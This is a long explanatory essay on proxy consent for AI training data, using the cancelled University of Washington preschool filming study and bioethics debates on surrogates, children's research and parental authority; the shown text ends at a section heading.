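# Proxy consent for AI training data: who may agree for people who cannot

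## What does it mean to consent to AI training for someone else?

Proxy consent means that one person or body agrees to something done to another person or with that person's data. It has long been used in medicine, where parents agree to a child's operation and relatives or guardians decide for a patient who can no longer follow a doctor's explanation. It has become an issue in artificial intelligence because developers train models (programs that learn patterns from many examples) on photographs, recordings, messages and medical files. Many of the people in that material are infants, schoolchildren or adults with advanced dementia. Some are dead, and a great many do not know that anyone is using their data. When anybody agrees on their behalf, it is usually a parent, school, employer, online platform or trustee.

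### The University of Washington preschool study

A study that the University of Washington cancelled in May 2026 raised most of the difficulties with proxy consent. Gail Joseph, who works on early childhood education, and the university's Cultivate Learning team planned to film preschool classrooms and use the footage to develop AI tools for assessing how well teachers and children interact. Parents objected, and the university had dropped the plan by the time Cox (2026) reported it for the news site 404 Media in *Researchers Wanted Preschool Teachers to Wear Cameras to Train AI*.

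In the University of Washington's *Parent/Guardian Permission Form*, researchers asked parents and guardians to allow filming with a small camera on the lead teacher, a fixed camera in the room, or both. They would record for up to 150 minutes on each of up to four visits in a month, or as much as ten hours per classroom. Trained staff would score the videos with established observation tools, and the team would use the scores to train "secure, private" models. Clips could also go into academic publications, conference talks, demonstration videos and a restricted dataset for other researchers. The form qualified the whole list with the words "but not limited to".

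Parents could refuse, or withdraw a child later, without affecting the child's place in the programme. After a withdrawal, the team would remove any recordings that included the child. But if the team had already used the footage to train a model or grouped it with other data, "it may not be possible to remove your child's data".

Accounts differ on what would have happened if a family had refused or never answered. One parent understood that the researchers would film a child unless the family opted out. She told 404 Media that parents had to question staff to learn of a plan to put stickers on children who opted out, and that nobody explained whether the camera would still film those children. The university's spokespeople described stricter rules. Jackson Holtz said that "if even a single family decided to opt out", the researchers would exclude the entire classroom. David Rey, in a statement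 for the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Parents Revolt After College Tries Surveillance Experiment On Kids, Report Shows*, called participation "contingent upon receiving parental permission for all children".

These two statements differ slightly. A family that never returned the form might count as willing on Holtz's wording, but on Rey's it would not have been filmed. The form fits either reading, since it opens with a request "for your permission" and ends with a reminder that parents may decline. 404 Media at first called the programme opt-out without qualification, but now attributes that reading to the parent and includes the university's position. Both accounts may well be accurate, because the university may have meant to require every family's agreement while its handout left at least one careful reader believing that not replying counted as agreement, and families can act only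 on the rule they know about.

### What makes consent valid

The usual standard for valid consent comes from medicine. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) traces it through the Nuremberg Code, a response to wartime medical atrocities, to the bioethics of the 1970s, which settled on three requirements: the person has the capacity to decide, has adequate information, and chooses voluntarily. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also requires a clear affirmative act and specific consent for each purpose, and it lets people withdraw their consent at any time.

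The preschool form met that standard only partly. Its weakest point on information was language. The parent who spoke to Cox was a native English speaker and still had "a slew of questions", and she said that many families at the school were migrants who received no version in their own languages. Faith Boninger of the National Education Policy Center, who had seen only excerpts, wanted to know who might receive the data, how long the researchers would keep it and who was funding the work. According to PetaPixel's *Plan For Teachers to Record Children For AI Training Purposes Scrapped* (2026), she also objected to the phrase "not limited to" because it leaves room for unforeseen uses.

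The form did better on voluntariness, because a child faced no penalty if a parent refused. Under the whole-classroom rule, no child would have been the only one wearing a sticker, but a reluctant parent would have known that refusing ended the project for everyone else's children too. The form did poorly on specificity, because a single permission covered a coaching tool, published clips and research yet to be designed. The researchers were at least candid that parents might eventually be unable to withdraw consent. The GDPR would not have governed a study in Washington State, so the comparison here is an ethical one.

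Pistilli and Trevelin doubt that better drafting could fix problems like these. They describe a "scope problem" in which a person can agree to a first use of data but cannot foresee what a generative model (one that produces new text, images or sound) will make from it. In their example, a voice actor agrees to narrate audiobooks, and the recordings then allow a model to imitate the actor's voice making political endorsements. The argument is persuasive for generative models but weaker for a model that only rates classroom interaction, because one sentence could explain its range of outputs to a parent. In the preschool study, the open-endedness came mostly from the reuse clauses, which the researchers could have written more narrowly.

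### Permission, assent and dissent

All of this assumes that the person who agrees is the person in the data. When a parent consents for a child, the researchers inform the parent and the parent chooses, but the child is the one in the footage. The power to withdraw ought to pass at some point from the parent to the grown child, so some ethicists favour re-consent, which means asking people for their own consent once they can give it.

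US research rules mark the difference by calling a parent's agreement "permission" rather than consent. The University of Washington's *GUIDANCE Involvement of Children in Research* explains that the federal rules for children replace consent with this permission and the child's assent. The eCFR's *§ 46.402 Definitions* (the eCFR is the online edition of US federal regulations) defines permission as a parent or guardian's agreement to the child's taking part. It defines assent as the child's own "affirmative agreement", and a mere failure to object does not count. These definitions date largely from 1983.

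That list does not include dissent, which ordinarily means a refusal expressed in words or behaviour. Dissent matters because small children are better at refusing than at agreeing. A four-year-old can say that she does not want to be on camera, even though she cannot weigh the merits of training a model. Under the University of Washington's *WORKSHEET Children*, the university's review board, which vets research on people, need not require assent from children so limited in age or maturity that they "cannot reasonably be consulted". The preschool form did not include a step for asking the children anything.

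Some school researchers use "passive" consent, in which they write to families and treat everyone who does not object as having agreed. The University of Oregon's *Passive Parental Consent (opt-out consent)* permits this only where a board could have waived consent altogether. For instance, the study must carry no more than minimal risk and be impracticable if signed permission were required. Families must receive the letter at least two weeks ahead, and researchers may not send it home with the child. The university also rules out passive consent when researchers will record participants, partly because Oregon law forbids recording people without consent. These rules come from another institution in another state, but they suggest why the dispute over "opt-out" mattered so much in Washington. If silence had counted as a yes, the researchers would in effect have been working without permission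 from the families who stayed silent.

### Who cannot answer, whose answer does not count, and whom nobody asked

Capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision, so it can vary from one decision to the next. Someone with moderate dementia, for example, may be able to choose which relative should handle her affairs but not to assess an agreement about training data. Similarly, the Belmont Report, the 1979 statement of principles behind US research rules, states that people should choose what happens to them "to the degree that they are capable" (quoted by Metro State University).

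Infants, adults who have lost capacity, and the dead cannot consent. An infant has never held a view about data but will probably hold one later. Adults with advanced dementia and the dead once had views, but the dead can no longer renew or revoke theirs. The options for these people are to ask a proxy, to apply a rule that doesn't require consent, or not to use their data.

Many teenagers understand a data agreement about as well as their parents do, but the law gives their consent less weight. How much less depends on the activity, because federal research rules define children as people below the legal age to consent to the procedures involved. In Washington State, minors can agree alone to certain kinds of care, including birth control and outpatient mental health treatment, and can therefore consent to research that involves that care. Under the university's guidance, the research must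 also involve more than "just analyses of records". A seventeen-year-old might thus be able to enrol herself in a study of a treatment, yet need a parent's permission, unless a board waived it, before researchers could train a model on the records of that same treatment.

Some people could have answered for themselves but were never asked. Pistilli and Trevelin cite Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition tool from billions of photographs on social media and other websites without telling the people in them. The same thing happens on a smaller scale when someone hands over data that includes a bystander, meaning a person who appears in the data but was not asked. A grandparent who walked through the preschool's morning recording would be a bystander. The usual reason for proxy consent is that the person cannot answer, so it is hardest to justify here. Cost and inconvenience may still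 be reasons not to ask, but they serve the developer rather than the person in the data.

### From a record to a trained model

What exactly does a proxy agree to? The preschool plan makes a convenient example, since the form described most of the steps.

The first step is collection, when a camera records a child talking to a teacher. The recording is then stored as a file on university systems, where anyone with access can find it, copy it or delete it. Disclosure comes next, when the holder lets somebody else have the data. The preschool team might have sent video to cloud-based AI services, which could have kept it for a limited time, up to 55 days in the form's example. The services' contracts would have barred them from using it to train or improve their own products. That restriction depends on the difference between training, which changes a model, and running a finished model on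 a video, which produces an output and leaves the model as it was.

Training works roughly as follows. A human coder watches a clip and gives it a score, say 5. The model's behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and at the start these might produce a score of 3 for the same clip. The training software measures the error, works out for each parameter whether raising or lowering it would shrink that error, and nudges it accordingly:

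new value = old value − step size × slope of the error with respect to that parameter

It repeats this over all the clips, usually many times, so each parameter ends up reflecting a little of very many clips and none corresponds to any one child.

The last step is release, when the developer gives other people the model or puts it into a product. The preschool form described private models for the research team. In Cultivate Learning's *SABOL Vision Lab*, the team describes a wider goal of wearable technology that would advise teachers in real time as they work with children, which gives some idea of where such models might eventually be used.

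Training on a video differs from storing it largely in how much control remains afterward. Whoever holds a video can lock it away, correct its label or erase that copy. Erasing the video after training doesn't change the model's parameters, and every copy of the model keeps the effects of training on it. Pistilli and Trevelin conclude that nobody can meaningfully withdraw consent at that point without complete retraining, which is costly. How much a model retains of any one record, and how much of that can be removed, are separate technical questions. Storage and disclosure, however, carry most of the risk of exposure, because a leaked video shows a particular child on a particular morning, while a model that outputs classroom ratings probably reveals very little about her. A parent might sensibly accept training but refuse storage and disclosure, or the reverse, but the preschool form offered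 a single permission for both.

De-identification can take the decision away from the proxy. It means removing the details that readily identify a person, such as names and faces, and many rules then allow the data to be used without consent. The preschool researchers reserved the right to de-identify a child's information and share it with other investigators without further permission. For information that might still identify the child, a review board would have decided whether to ask the parents again. Video of small children is hard to de-identify, and the team promised to blur faces in publications only "whenever possible". In guidance that took effect in August 2025, the University of Washington itself warned that AI systems may re-identify people in data that previously counted as de-identified, and it began to require board review of some studies that had not needed it before. Researchers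 must also tell participants about the limits on removing their data from a model. The guidance covers only School of Medicine research that involves the school's patients or data, so it did not apply to the preschool study.

### Legal authority and moral legitimacy

A person has legal authority to agree for someone else when the law recognises the agreement, so that relying on it does not itself break the law. An agreement is morally legitimate when it gives a good reason to go ahead that the person the data is about could fairly accept. An agreement often meets both conditions, but it can meet either one without the other.

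For US research purposes, a parent is a biological or adoptive parent, and a guardian is someone whom state or local law authorises to consent to the child's general medical care. A grandmother who has raised a child since birth without a court order may be neither, in which case she cannot give permission, however well she knows the child. A father who signs an English form he cannot read has full authority, and for a minimal-risk study his signature alone is enough under the federal rules. But his agreement is almost no evidence of whether the study is acceptable for his child. A review board may also waive parental permission for minimal-risk research that would otherwise be impracticable, provided the waiver does not harm the children's rights or welfare. Such research is lawful, but its moral justification cannot be consent.

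A signature from the right person makes consent legally valid, but whether it is morally valid depends on how the proxy decided, whether by the child's likely wishes or by the child's interests, and on whether the proxy had the power to permit that use.

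## What gives one person the right to decide for another?

Medical ethicists have the most developed answers, because doctors often need a decision about a patient who cannot make one. Much of the later debate starts from *Deciding for Others* (1989), by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. They argue that competent patients are asked to consent because people have an interest in running their lives by their own values and can usually tell which option will suit them. On their account, a proxy has authority as long as the proxy serves the patient's values and well-being.

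Buchanan and Brock give proxies three rules in a fixed order. If the person left instructions while competent (an advance directive) that cover the decision, the proxy follows them. Otherwise the proxy uses substituted judgment, deciding as the person would have decided in the circumstances. A proxy who knows too little about the person to do that uses the best-interests standard and chooses whatever best promotes the person's interests. In an encyclopedia entry, *Surrogate Decision-Making*, Brock explains that this usually means choosing what most reasonable people would choose, since nobody has evidence of how the patient differs from them.

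The order has a well-known hard case. A man says, while he is well, that he would want no life-sustaining treatment if dementia ever left him unable to recognise his family. Years later his dementia is that severe, but he enjoys watching television, and he gets pneumonia that antibiotics would cure. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser argues that his present interests should override his earlier instruction. She also doubts whether someone so changed is still the person who gave the instruction, and if he is not, it has no more authority over him than a stranger's preference.

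Defenders of the instruction appeal to precedent autonomy. On the "extension view" described in *Consent for others*, a person's right to decide for herself extends to the time after she loses capacity. Brock (1996), in *What Is the Moral Authority of Family Members to Act as Surrogates*, adds that even if personal identity comes in degrees, there may be good policy reasons to set a low bar for counting as the same person, because otherwise nobody could rely on an advance directive. He accepts that ethicists do not agree on cases like this one.

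### How well proxies predict a person's wishes

Substituted judgment works only if the proxy knows what the person would have wanted, and the evidence on that is discouraging. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises a systematic review that the same researchers published in 2006. In each of the 16 studies reviewed, researchers described a hypothetical illness to patients, such as a stroke followed by a coma, and asked whether they would want treatments like resuscitation. Separately, they asked each patient's surrogate (the usual medical word for a proxy) to predict the answers. Across 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired answers from 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, surrogates were right about 68% of the time.

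*Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, a paper on a randomised trial, gives more detail from the same review. The 95% confidence interval ran from 63% to 72%. Surrogates scored 79% on questions about the patient's current health but only 58% on scenarios involving dementia, where guessing yes or no at random would score 50%.

Surrogates whom patients had picked themselves predicted the patients' wishes no more accurately than next of kin did, and discussing preferences beforehand did not improve accuracy. *I Wish I Knew*, a 2025 study of older couples, likewise found that advance care planning did not significantly predict how accurately people reported their partners' preferences. *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) suggests part of the reason. Its 153 participants, all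 in relationships, made end-of-life choices for themselves and for their partners, and predicted what their partners would choose. They expected their partners to choose much as they would. The surrogates in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* believed that they should respect their partners' wishes but could not entirely put their own aside.

Brock replies that findings like these give no reason to replace the family with a doctor or a lawyer, because nobody else predicts better. But Shalowitz and colleagues found that a simple rule, based on surveys of what most Americans want, predicts about as well. The rule was to assume that a patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate. On a subset of fairly easy scenarios, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates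 were right 78.4% of the time.

A rule like that overrides everyone in the minority. If a survey found that 60% of older adults would let a developer train on their medical scans, a developer who relied on it to use everybody's scans would be acting against the wishes of as many as four people in ten. A daughter who guesses her mother's wishes wrongly makes a mistake about only one person, and she might know that her mother's views were unusual.

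None of the reviewed scenarios concerned data, and more than 90% involved treatment to save or sustain life. Most families have probably talked more about comas than about AI training, so a son's prediction that his mother "wouldn't mind" a company using her recordings probably deserves less trust than the 68% figure suggests.

### What parents may choose for a child

Substituted judgment cannot be used for a person who has never held any values. Brock says of newborns and young children that "there is no patient self-determination to be respected". A parent's guess about what an infant will think at thirty is partly a decision about what the child should come to think, because the parent's choices will help form those opinions.

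Decisions for young children usually rest on the child's best interests, which Buchanan and Brock define as "acting so as to promote maximally the good of the individual". Diekema (2004), in *Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment*, objects that hardly any parent could meet this standard if people took it literally. For example, a parent who drives out for a morning coffee with a child in the back seat exposes the child to a small risk for the parent's own pleasure, and few people would call that wrong. People also disagree about what is good for a child. Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse a blood transfusion may sincerely believe that they are protecting their child's salvation.

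Diekema, a paediatrician, was mainly interested in when the state should overrule parents. He proposes that it should do so only if their decision significantly raises the likelihood of serious harm compared with the other options. Among other conditions, the harm must be imminent, and the treatment the parents have refused must be necessary, proven to work and clearly better than what they prefer. In one of his examples, Delaware's Supreme Court let the parents of Colin Newmark, a boy with lymphoma, refuse chemotherapy that was dangerous and offered less than a 40% chance of survival. Diekema accepts that others might weigh those odds differently, but he thinks the court was right to focus on harm to the boy rather than on his parents' religion.

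The main objection to this harm threshold is that "harm" is no clearer than "best interests". Birchley (2015), in *Harm is all you need?*, tests the idea on English law, under which a court must already find harm, or a risk of it, before removing a child from home. He compares several cases in which childless couples paid for fertility treatment at African clinics and returned to Britain with babies who were not genetically theirs. All the couples looked after the babies very well, but one judge found a risk of harm and permanently removed the child, while in two other cases, according to press reports, the couple kept the baby.

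Diekema had already conceded that words like "serious" leave room for interpretation. His main objection to the best-interests standard was that it is the wrong standard for overruling parents, however precisely anyone defines it. Birchley's cases show that judges can apply a harm threshold inconsistently, but they don't show that courts should intervene whenever parents choose something less than the best.

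A threshold for intervention still leaves parents without guidance on what to choose. Lainie Friedman Ross, also a paediatrician and ethicist, proposes one principle for both purposes, constrained parental autonomy. Ross argues that parents may trade one child's interests against the rest of the family's if they meet every child's basic needs, including whatever the child needs to become an autonomous adult. Outsiders should accept "good enough decisions", a phrase of hers that Quist (2019) quotes in *Pediatric Decision Making*. Quist supports Ross but points out that people may disagree about a fair balance within a family just as they disagree about what is best. A defender of Ross could reply that people agree more easily on a minimum than on an ideal, which seems right for food and schooling but less obvious for privacy.

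Bester (2018) defends the older standard in *The Best Interest Standard and Children*, arguing that critics often attack a version of it that no one seriously holds. The positions have since moved closer. After a symposium in June 2022, 17 scholars, including Bester, Diekema and Ross, agreed on six recommendations, according to Rotermund in *SLU Ethicists, Leading Scholars Publish Guidance for Parents, Physicians Making Medical Decisions*. They said parents should protect and promote their child's health interests while balancing them against other obligations. Clinicians should seek state intervention when gentler measures have failed and the parents' decision either threatens serious, imminent harm or neglects the child's basic interests. The group left open whether the recommendations apply to newborns, teenagers and wards of the state.

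### Choices that belong to the future adult

A parent's decision might harm nobody and still take away a choice that the child should have made later. In 1980, the philosopher Joel Feinberg called this a threat to the child's "right to an open future". He argued that children hold certain "autonomy rights in escrow" (quoted in *Child's Right to an Open Future*, 2001) until they are old enough to use them. An infant cannot walk yet, but cutting off the infant's legs would violate the later adult's right to walk. Training a model on a child's data raises a much milder version of the same worry, because the training is so hard to reverse.

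One difficulty with a child's right to an open future is that every upbringing closes off some futures. A girl who spends her childhood practising the violin will probably never be an Olympic swimmer, but her parents have not wronged her. In *No right to an open future*, Millum goes further and finds no convincing argument for a distinctive right of this kind. He thinks any sound claims made in its name rest on the child's interests or on other rights that nobody disputes.

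Feinberg's supporters could accept most of this and keep the practical advice. If a decision is permanent, concerns something that adults normally decide for themselves, and can wait without much loss, a parent has good reason to leave it for the child to make later. How strong the reason is depends on what the data reveals. It is much stronger for a genome or years of home video than for a cough recorded without a name.

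### Proxies with interests of their own

Feinberg's language of rights held in trust suggests comparing proxies to trustees. A trustee is a kind of fiduciary, someone who holds power over another person's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit. On a strict fiduciary view, a proxy has no authority over decisions in which they have a personal interest, just as a trustee normally may not sell trust property to himself. Peter Vallentyne takes a related view of parents in *The Rights and Duties of Childrearing* (2003). He argues that people may hold rights over a child only while this serves the child's best interest, and that parents therefore have far fewer rights than most people think.

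The comparison with legal trusts is not exact. Pike (2020), in *The Trust Model of Children's Rights*, finds it unclear who grants a moral trust, how the trustee is selected and who the proper beneficiaries are. A strict rule against conflicts of interest would also disqualify nearly every relative. Brock describes adults who look after a parent with Alzheimer's disease at home and have a large stake in almost every decision about the parent's care. He concludes that a conflict of interest alone shouldn't disqualify a proxy, who should lose the role only for failing to give "due weight" to the person's needs. He adds that fairness sometimes requires the family to count its own interests.

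Brock's tolerance makes sense for relatives, who share the person's life and bear the burden of care. That reason does not apply to a company that wants the data, or to a hospital or school that would profit from the model. The strict rule seems right for these organizations, which can ask a proxy to agree but should not be the proxy. Parents who post or sell recordings of their children fall somewhere in between, because the money or attention gives them an interest unrelated to raising the child.

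Diekema would ignore a parent's reasons and look only at the likely harm. Ethicists still disagree about this, and *Parental Reasons, Ethical Responses* (Kingsley and Derrington, 2025) sets out the current debate. Diekema's view works well for transfusions, since a child who needs blood is in the same danger whatever the parents' motives. It works less well for training data, where the harm to one child is often too small or too uncertain to decide the matter. A parent's reasons may then be the best evidence of whether anybody thought about the child.

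### An infant, a 15-year-old and a woman with dementia

Suppose a developer wants a recording of a six-month-old's cough to train a model that detects chest infections. The infant has left no instructions and has no values for a proxy to apply, so the parents must turn to her best interests. Let V(n) be the value of a model trained on n recordings to a child who uses it, and let p be the chance that this particular child ever will. Her expected gain from contributing is then

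p × [V(n) − V(n − 1)]

and her best interests favour contributing only if this exceeds the cost to her, mostly in lost privacy. The term in brackets is usually tiny. Assume, purely for illustration, that a model's error rate equals one divided by the square root of the number of recordings. With 10,000 recordings it makes a mistake once in every 100 uses. One more recording prevents about one mistake in two million uses, and by the time the model is ready the infant may be too old to benefit. Even a very small privacy cost would outweigh that.

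There are exceptions. If doctors know of only thirty children with a disorder, one more child's record could noticeably improve a model that the same child will need. A speech aid that learns from a disabled child's own voice benefits her directly. A payment into her savings account might also be enough to justify consent, but it would give her parents a reason to look less closely at the risks.

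The other standards give little guidance on the cough recording. A court applying the harm threshold would have no reason to stop the parents if the developer kept the recording secure. But Diekema designed his conditions for parents who refuse something their child needs, and these parents would be agreeing to something their child does not need. Ross would probably also leave the decision to them. On Feinberg's view they should hesitate, though only slightly if the recording does not name the child.

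Suppose a clinic wants to use videos of a 15-year-old's physiotherapy to train a model that assesses movement. Her father agrees, but she refuses, so nobody has to guess her wishes. According to Anderson (2006), in *Parental Consent for Pediatric Research*, Ross holds that parents may make a child take part in research that could treat the child's illness, but she supports limiting their right to override the child's refusal when there is no prospect of direct benefit. Ross also opposes waiving parental permission for research of that kind. Applied to training data, her view would require both the father and the daughter to agree.

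English law gives a mature teenager's consent more weight than her refusal. Allen, Earp and Wilkinson (2025) explain in *AI-assisted consent in paediatric medicine* that a child under 16 who understands a treatment well enough can consent to it, but her parents or a court may override her refusal if the treatment is in her best interests. That exception exists to get treatment to a child who needs it, and being in a training set is not treatment. The harm threshold was never meant for this question and protects her poorly, since her father's agreement probably wouldn't expose her to serious harm. Waiting until she turns 18 would delay the clinic by three years at most, and Feinberg's argument would favour waiting even if she had no firm opinion.

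The third person is a woman with advanced dementia who once told her son that researchers were welcome to her medical records. A company now wants to train a commercial voice assistant on old recordings of her speech. Her remark is too vague to count as an advance directive, but it can inform a substituted judgment. It is good evidence that she would have shared scans with a university hospital, but weak evidence that she would have agreed to the voice assistant, because she was talking about records and research. Her son also has to be careful not to substitute his own opinion of the company for hers. Participants in the study by Batteux and colleagues tended to do this with their partners.

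Dresser's objection has less force here than in the pneumonia case, because using the woman's old recordings in line with her earlier view hardly affects her daily life now. But if new recordings required a microphone by the bed and it frightened her, her son should refuse, whatever she once said. And if he can find no evidence that she would have agreed to the voice assistant, he must decide by her best interests, which give him as little reason to say yes as the infant's parents had.

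### Whether anyone has a duty to contribute

If every parent reasoned only from their own child's best interests, there might be no recordings and so no cough detector, which would leave every child worse off than if all the parents had agreed. In the terms used above, a child gains almost nothing from her own recording but might gain p × V(n) from everybody's. Older medicine also depended on studies of earlier children, so an infant who gives something for the next generation is repaying a benefit she has already received. In the 1970s, the theologians Paul Ramsey and Richard McCormick argued over whether parents may volunteer a child for medical research for such reasons.

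Brock's work offers some support for counting other people's interests. Under substituted judgment, a proxy gives them whatever weight the person would have given them, so the son may honour his mother's generosity if he has evidence of it. People who have never been competent have no past wishes to follow, and Brock thinks that effects on others may matter relatively more for them. Taken alone, that would make infants the easiest people to volunteer, but he is chiefly thinking of effects on relatives and carers, whose lives a decision can change, not on a software company's customers. He also doubts whether anyone can justify giving others' interests direct weight only when the patient is incompetent, since neither law nor practice requires competent patients to consider them.

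The same doubt applies to a duty to provide training data. An adult who declines to donate her scans might deserve criticism for selfishness, but a hospital that respects her refusal cannot fairly hold an infant to a stricter duty. At most, then, the duty gives parents a reason to say yes. It does not entitle a developer to go ahead without them or to ignore a teenager's refusal. The argument from children as a group is also about having enough recordings, which willing families may be able to supply.

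Whether parents can appeal to a duty to other children when they contribute their own child's data also depends on what the model is for. A cough detector that hospitals actually use on infants benefits children as a group, but a voice assistant trained on nursery recordings and sold to adults does not, so parents could not appeal to that duty as a reason to contribute to it.

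## May parents enrol a child in research that will not help the child?

Ramsey and McCormick disagreed about what ethicists call non-therapeutic research, which aims to produce knowledge for other people and offers nothing to the child who takes part. A healthy toddler who gives a blood sample for a vaccine study takes part in this kind of research, and so does nearly every child whose records go into a training set, such as the infant with the cough. Ramsey thought no parent could agree to it, while McCormick thought parents could if the risk was negligible.

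### Ramsey's prohibition and McCormick's reply

*Non-Therapeutic Experimentation on Children* (Byrne, 1979) summarises the view Ramsey set out in *The Patient as Person* (1970). Ramsey held that a researcher and a subject are "joint adventurers" in a common cause, and that only the subject's free and informed consent can make them so. He allowed one exception. A doctor may presume the consent of someone in extreme danger who cannot speak, because the treatment is for that person. Parents may likewise accept an untested drug for a gravely ill child when other remedies have failed. But they may not volunteer a child for the good of others, even if the procedure is harmless, because that is "to treat a child as not a child". Ramsey pointed out that Anglo-American law counts touching someone without consent as a wrong even if it does no injury.

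McCormick replied in 1974 that a parent's consent to ordinary treatment is accepted because the parent can reasonably presume the child would agree. The child would agree, he argued, because life and health are goods that every human being ought to pursue. But people are social beings, so he thought they also ought to support the health of others when the burden is very small. A child therefore ought to take part in research that carries no discernible risk and no notable pain or inconvenience, and that promises considerable benefit, and a parent may presume the child's agreement to that too. If there was real risk or discomfort, he thought that no amount of benefit to others could justify the presumption.

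The fullest assessment from the period is *Research Involving Children* (1977), by the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, which Congress had created in 1974 to recommend rules for research. The report raised objections to both men's positions.

Ramsey's rule treats risk as irrelevant, so it forbids a harmless questionnaire as well as a dangerous operation. It would also end most research on conditions that only children have, such as the lung disease of premature babies. Ramsey appealed to Kant's principle that nobody should use a person merely as a means. The National Commission replied that an army uses a conscripted soldier as a means, but not merely as a means, because officers may not do whatever they like with him. Ramsey conceded that refusing to do important research on children might also be wrong, but he thought it better to err on the side of avoiding harm.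 That is reasonable when the harm is serious, but much less so when the risk is close to nil.

McCormick's argument has a worse problem, which is that what people ought to do is poor evidence of what they would agree to. Perhaps most healthy adults ought to give blood, but a nurse may not take it from a sleeping man on the ground that a decent person would have said yes. Ramsey argued that if researchers may treat a child as an adult who wills what he should, they may treat any unwilling adult the same way. McCormick was prepared to accept that conclusion, since he favoured conscripting adults as well. His argument also leaves parents without a role, because if the child's duty justifies the research, their consent makes no difference to whether it is justified. The National Commission suggested a more charitable reading, in which the duty justifies the research and the parent's agreement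 is only a safeguard against abuse.

Even on that reading, someone has to explain how an infant can have duties. According to Byrne, the theologian William May thought that infants have none because they are not moral agents. In his view, parents may consent to treatment because they are obliged to care for the child, and that obligation gives them no reason to offer the child to researchers.

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin tried to defend McCormick's conclusion by asking only whether the child, if able to understand, could reasonably object. This avoids giving duties to babies, but someone else must still decide what is reasonable, and even adults may have no reasonable objection to things that still require their consent. The National Commission concluded that the absence of a reasonable objection might be necessary for using a child in research but could not be sufficient. The physicians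 Henry Beecher and William Bartholome proposed instead that taking part benefits children by teaching them unselfishness. Broström and Johansson, in *Involving children in non-therapeutic research*, call it "far too undeveloped to be taken seriously". The argument can't apply to a child who never learns that a developer used her scans.

Byrne's own position is the most useful of these for parents. He agrees with Ramsey and May that presumed consent is a fiction, but he lets parents agree on their own authority to simple procedures with no discernible risk, provided they take account of how the child reacts. A toddler usually shows whether she minds a stranger touching her. But she has no reaction to an X-ray already on file being used as training data, so her parents lack the evidence Byrne wanted them to use.

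### The four federal categories

In 1983 the Department of Health and Human Services turned much of the Commission's advice into regulations, which are now Subpart D of Part 46 in Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They apply to research that the department conducts or funds, and many universities apply them more widely. They may not cover a company that trains a model with its own money and data. Where they apply, a review board must place each study that involves children in one of four categories.

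Most studies of records would belong in the minimal-risk category, for which the board needs only adequate arrangements for parental permission and the child's assent. The National Commission had defined minimal risk by the daily life and routine examinations of *healthy* children. The regulations leave out the word "healthy", so a researcher could argue that more risk counts as minimal for a child with cancer, who has needles and scans every week, than for a healthy classmate, which would give the sick child less protection. The Commission also held that research collecting facts that could do harm if disclosed is not minimal risk unless confidentiality is adequately protected, and that the risk is more than minimal if researchers will share the information with an institution that may use it against the children. A dataset of teenagers' psychiatric notes could therefore exceed minimal risk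 because of who receives it, however well the hospital encrypts the files.

Research with more than minimal risk may go ahead if it offers the prospect of direct benefit to the child. The expected benefit must justify the risk, and the balance must be at least as good as that of the available alternatives. The usual case is a new drug for a child when standard treatment has failed. The Commission wanted boards to judge each procedure in a study separately, so that they would not use the benefit of a treatment to justify a risky test done only for science. By the same reasoning, a hospital that films an experimental treatment cannot count the treatment as a benefit of the filming.

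Even with drugs, ethicists disagree about what counts as direct benefit. Birko and Zawati (2026), in *More than one and less than many*, reviewed 16 papers on the duties of doctors who run early trials. One held that phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety and dose, offer no prospect of direct benefit because the researchers do not intend any. In another, most of the US public thought that the possible medical benefits of an average phase 1 childhood cancer trial justified its risks. If direct benefit is debatable for a drug that the child takes, a developer could hardly claim it for a model that the child may never use.

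A third category covers research with no prospect of direct benefit and a minor increase over minimal risk. The procedure must resemble what the child already undergoes, and the study must be likely to yield knowledge of vital importance about the child's own disorder or condition. A board might allow one extra spinal tap for a child with leukaemia who has them regularly. The National Commission reasoned that such a child knows what she is agreeing to, though it warned boards not to use familiarity as the main justification. Two of its eleven members, Robert Cooke and Robert Turtle, dissented only from this recommendation. Ramsey would have rejected it, and McCormick's limits on risk suggest that he would have too.

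A study that fits none of these categories can still go to the Secretary of Health and Human Services if it offers a chance to understand, prevent or relieve a serious problem affecting children's health or welfare. The Secretary consults experts and invites public comment before deciding. The Commission also wanted Congress to have time to step in on the most exceptional cases, but the regulations do not provide for that.

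### Permission, assent and how often anyone asks

One parent's permission can be enough for minimal-risk research and for research with a prospect of direct benefit. The other two categories require permission from both parents, unless one has died, is unknown, lacks capacity or cannot reasonably be reached, or only one has legal responsibility for the child.

The Commission proposed requiring assent from the age of seven. It would also have made a child's objection binding at any age, unless the research offered an important benefit that the child could not get elsewhere. The regulations set no age threshold. Instead, the board considers the children's age, maturity and psychological state. The board may waive assent if the research offers the kind of benefit the Commission described, or if the board could waive consent for adults in the same circumstances.

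Boards may also waive parental permission when it would not protect the child. For example, if a hospital wants to train a model to spot signs of abuse in medical records, asking the parents might mean asking the abuser. The board must then put another safeguard in place. The National Commission suggested appointing a nurse or social worker as a surrogate parent.

In practice, researchers often leave children out of the decision. *Why children's research assent matters* (Norberg Wieslander, Godskesen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which parents reported that up to a third of school-aged children had no part in deciding whether to join a randomised trial. The study concerned childhood cancer care, where parents and doctors sometimes shield children from distressing discussions, so the figure may not hold for other research. It also relies on the memories of parents, who might prefer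 to think they had included their child.

Children's lack of ability explains only part of this. Norberg Wieslander and colleagues cite evidence that many 12-year-olds can understand a study about as well as adults, and that children of five to seven can grasp key ideas about research and state a preference. They argue that researchers should always respect a child's refusal, because a study's benefits are always uncertain and a parent who overrides the child can therefore seldom be sure of helping. The Commission did not go this far.

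Researchers in a cancer trial at least meet the child whose help they want, so they can ask for her assent. Developers who train AI on old records never meet the children, and probably get assent from almost none of them.

### A court's limit on parents

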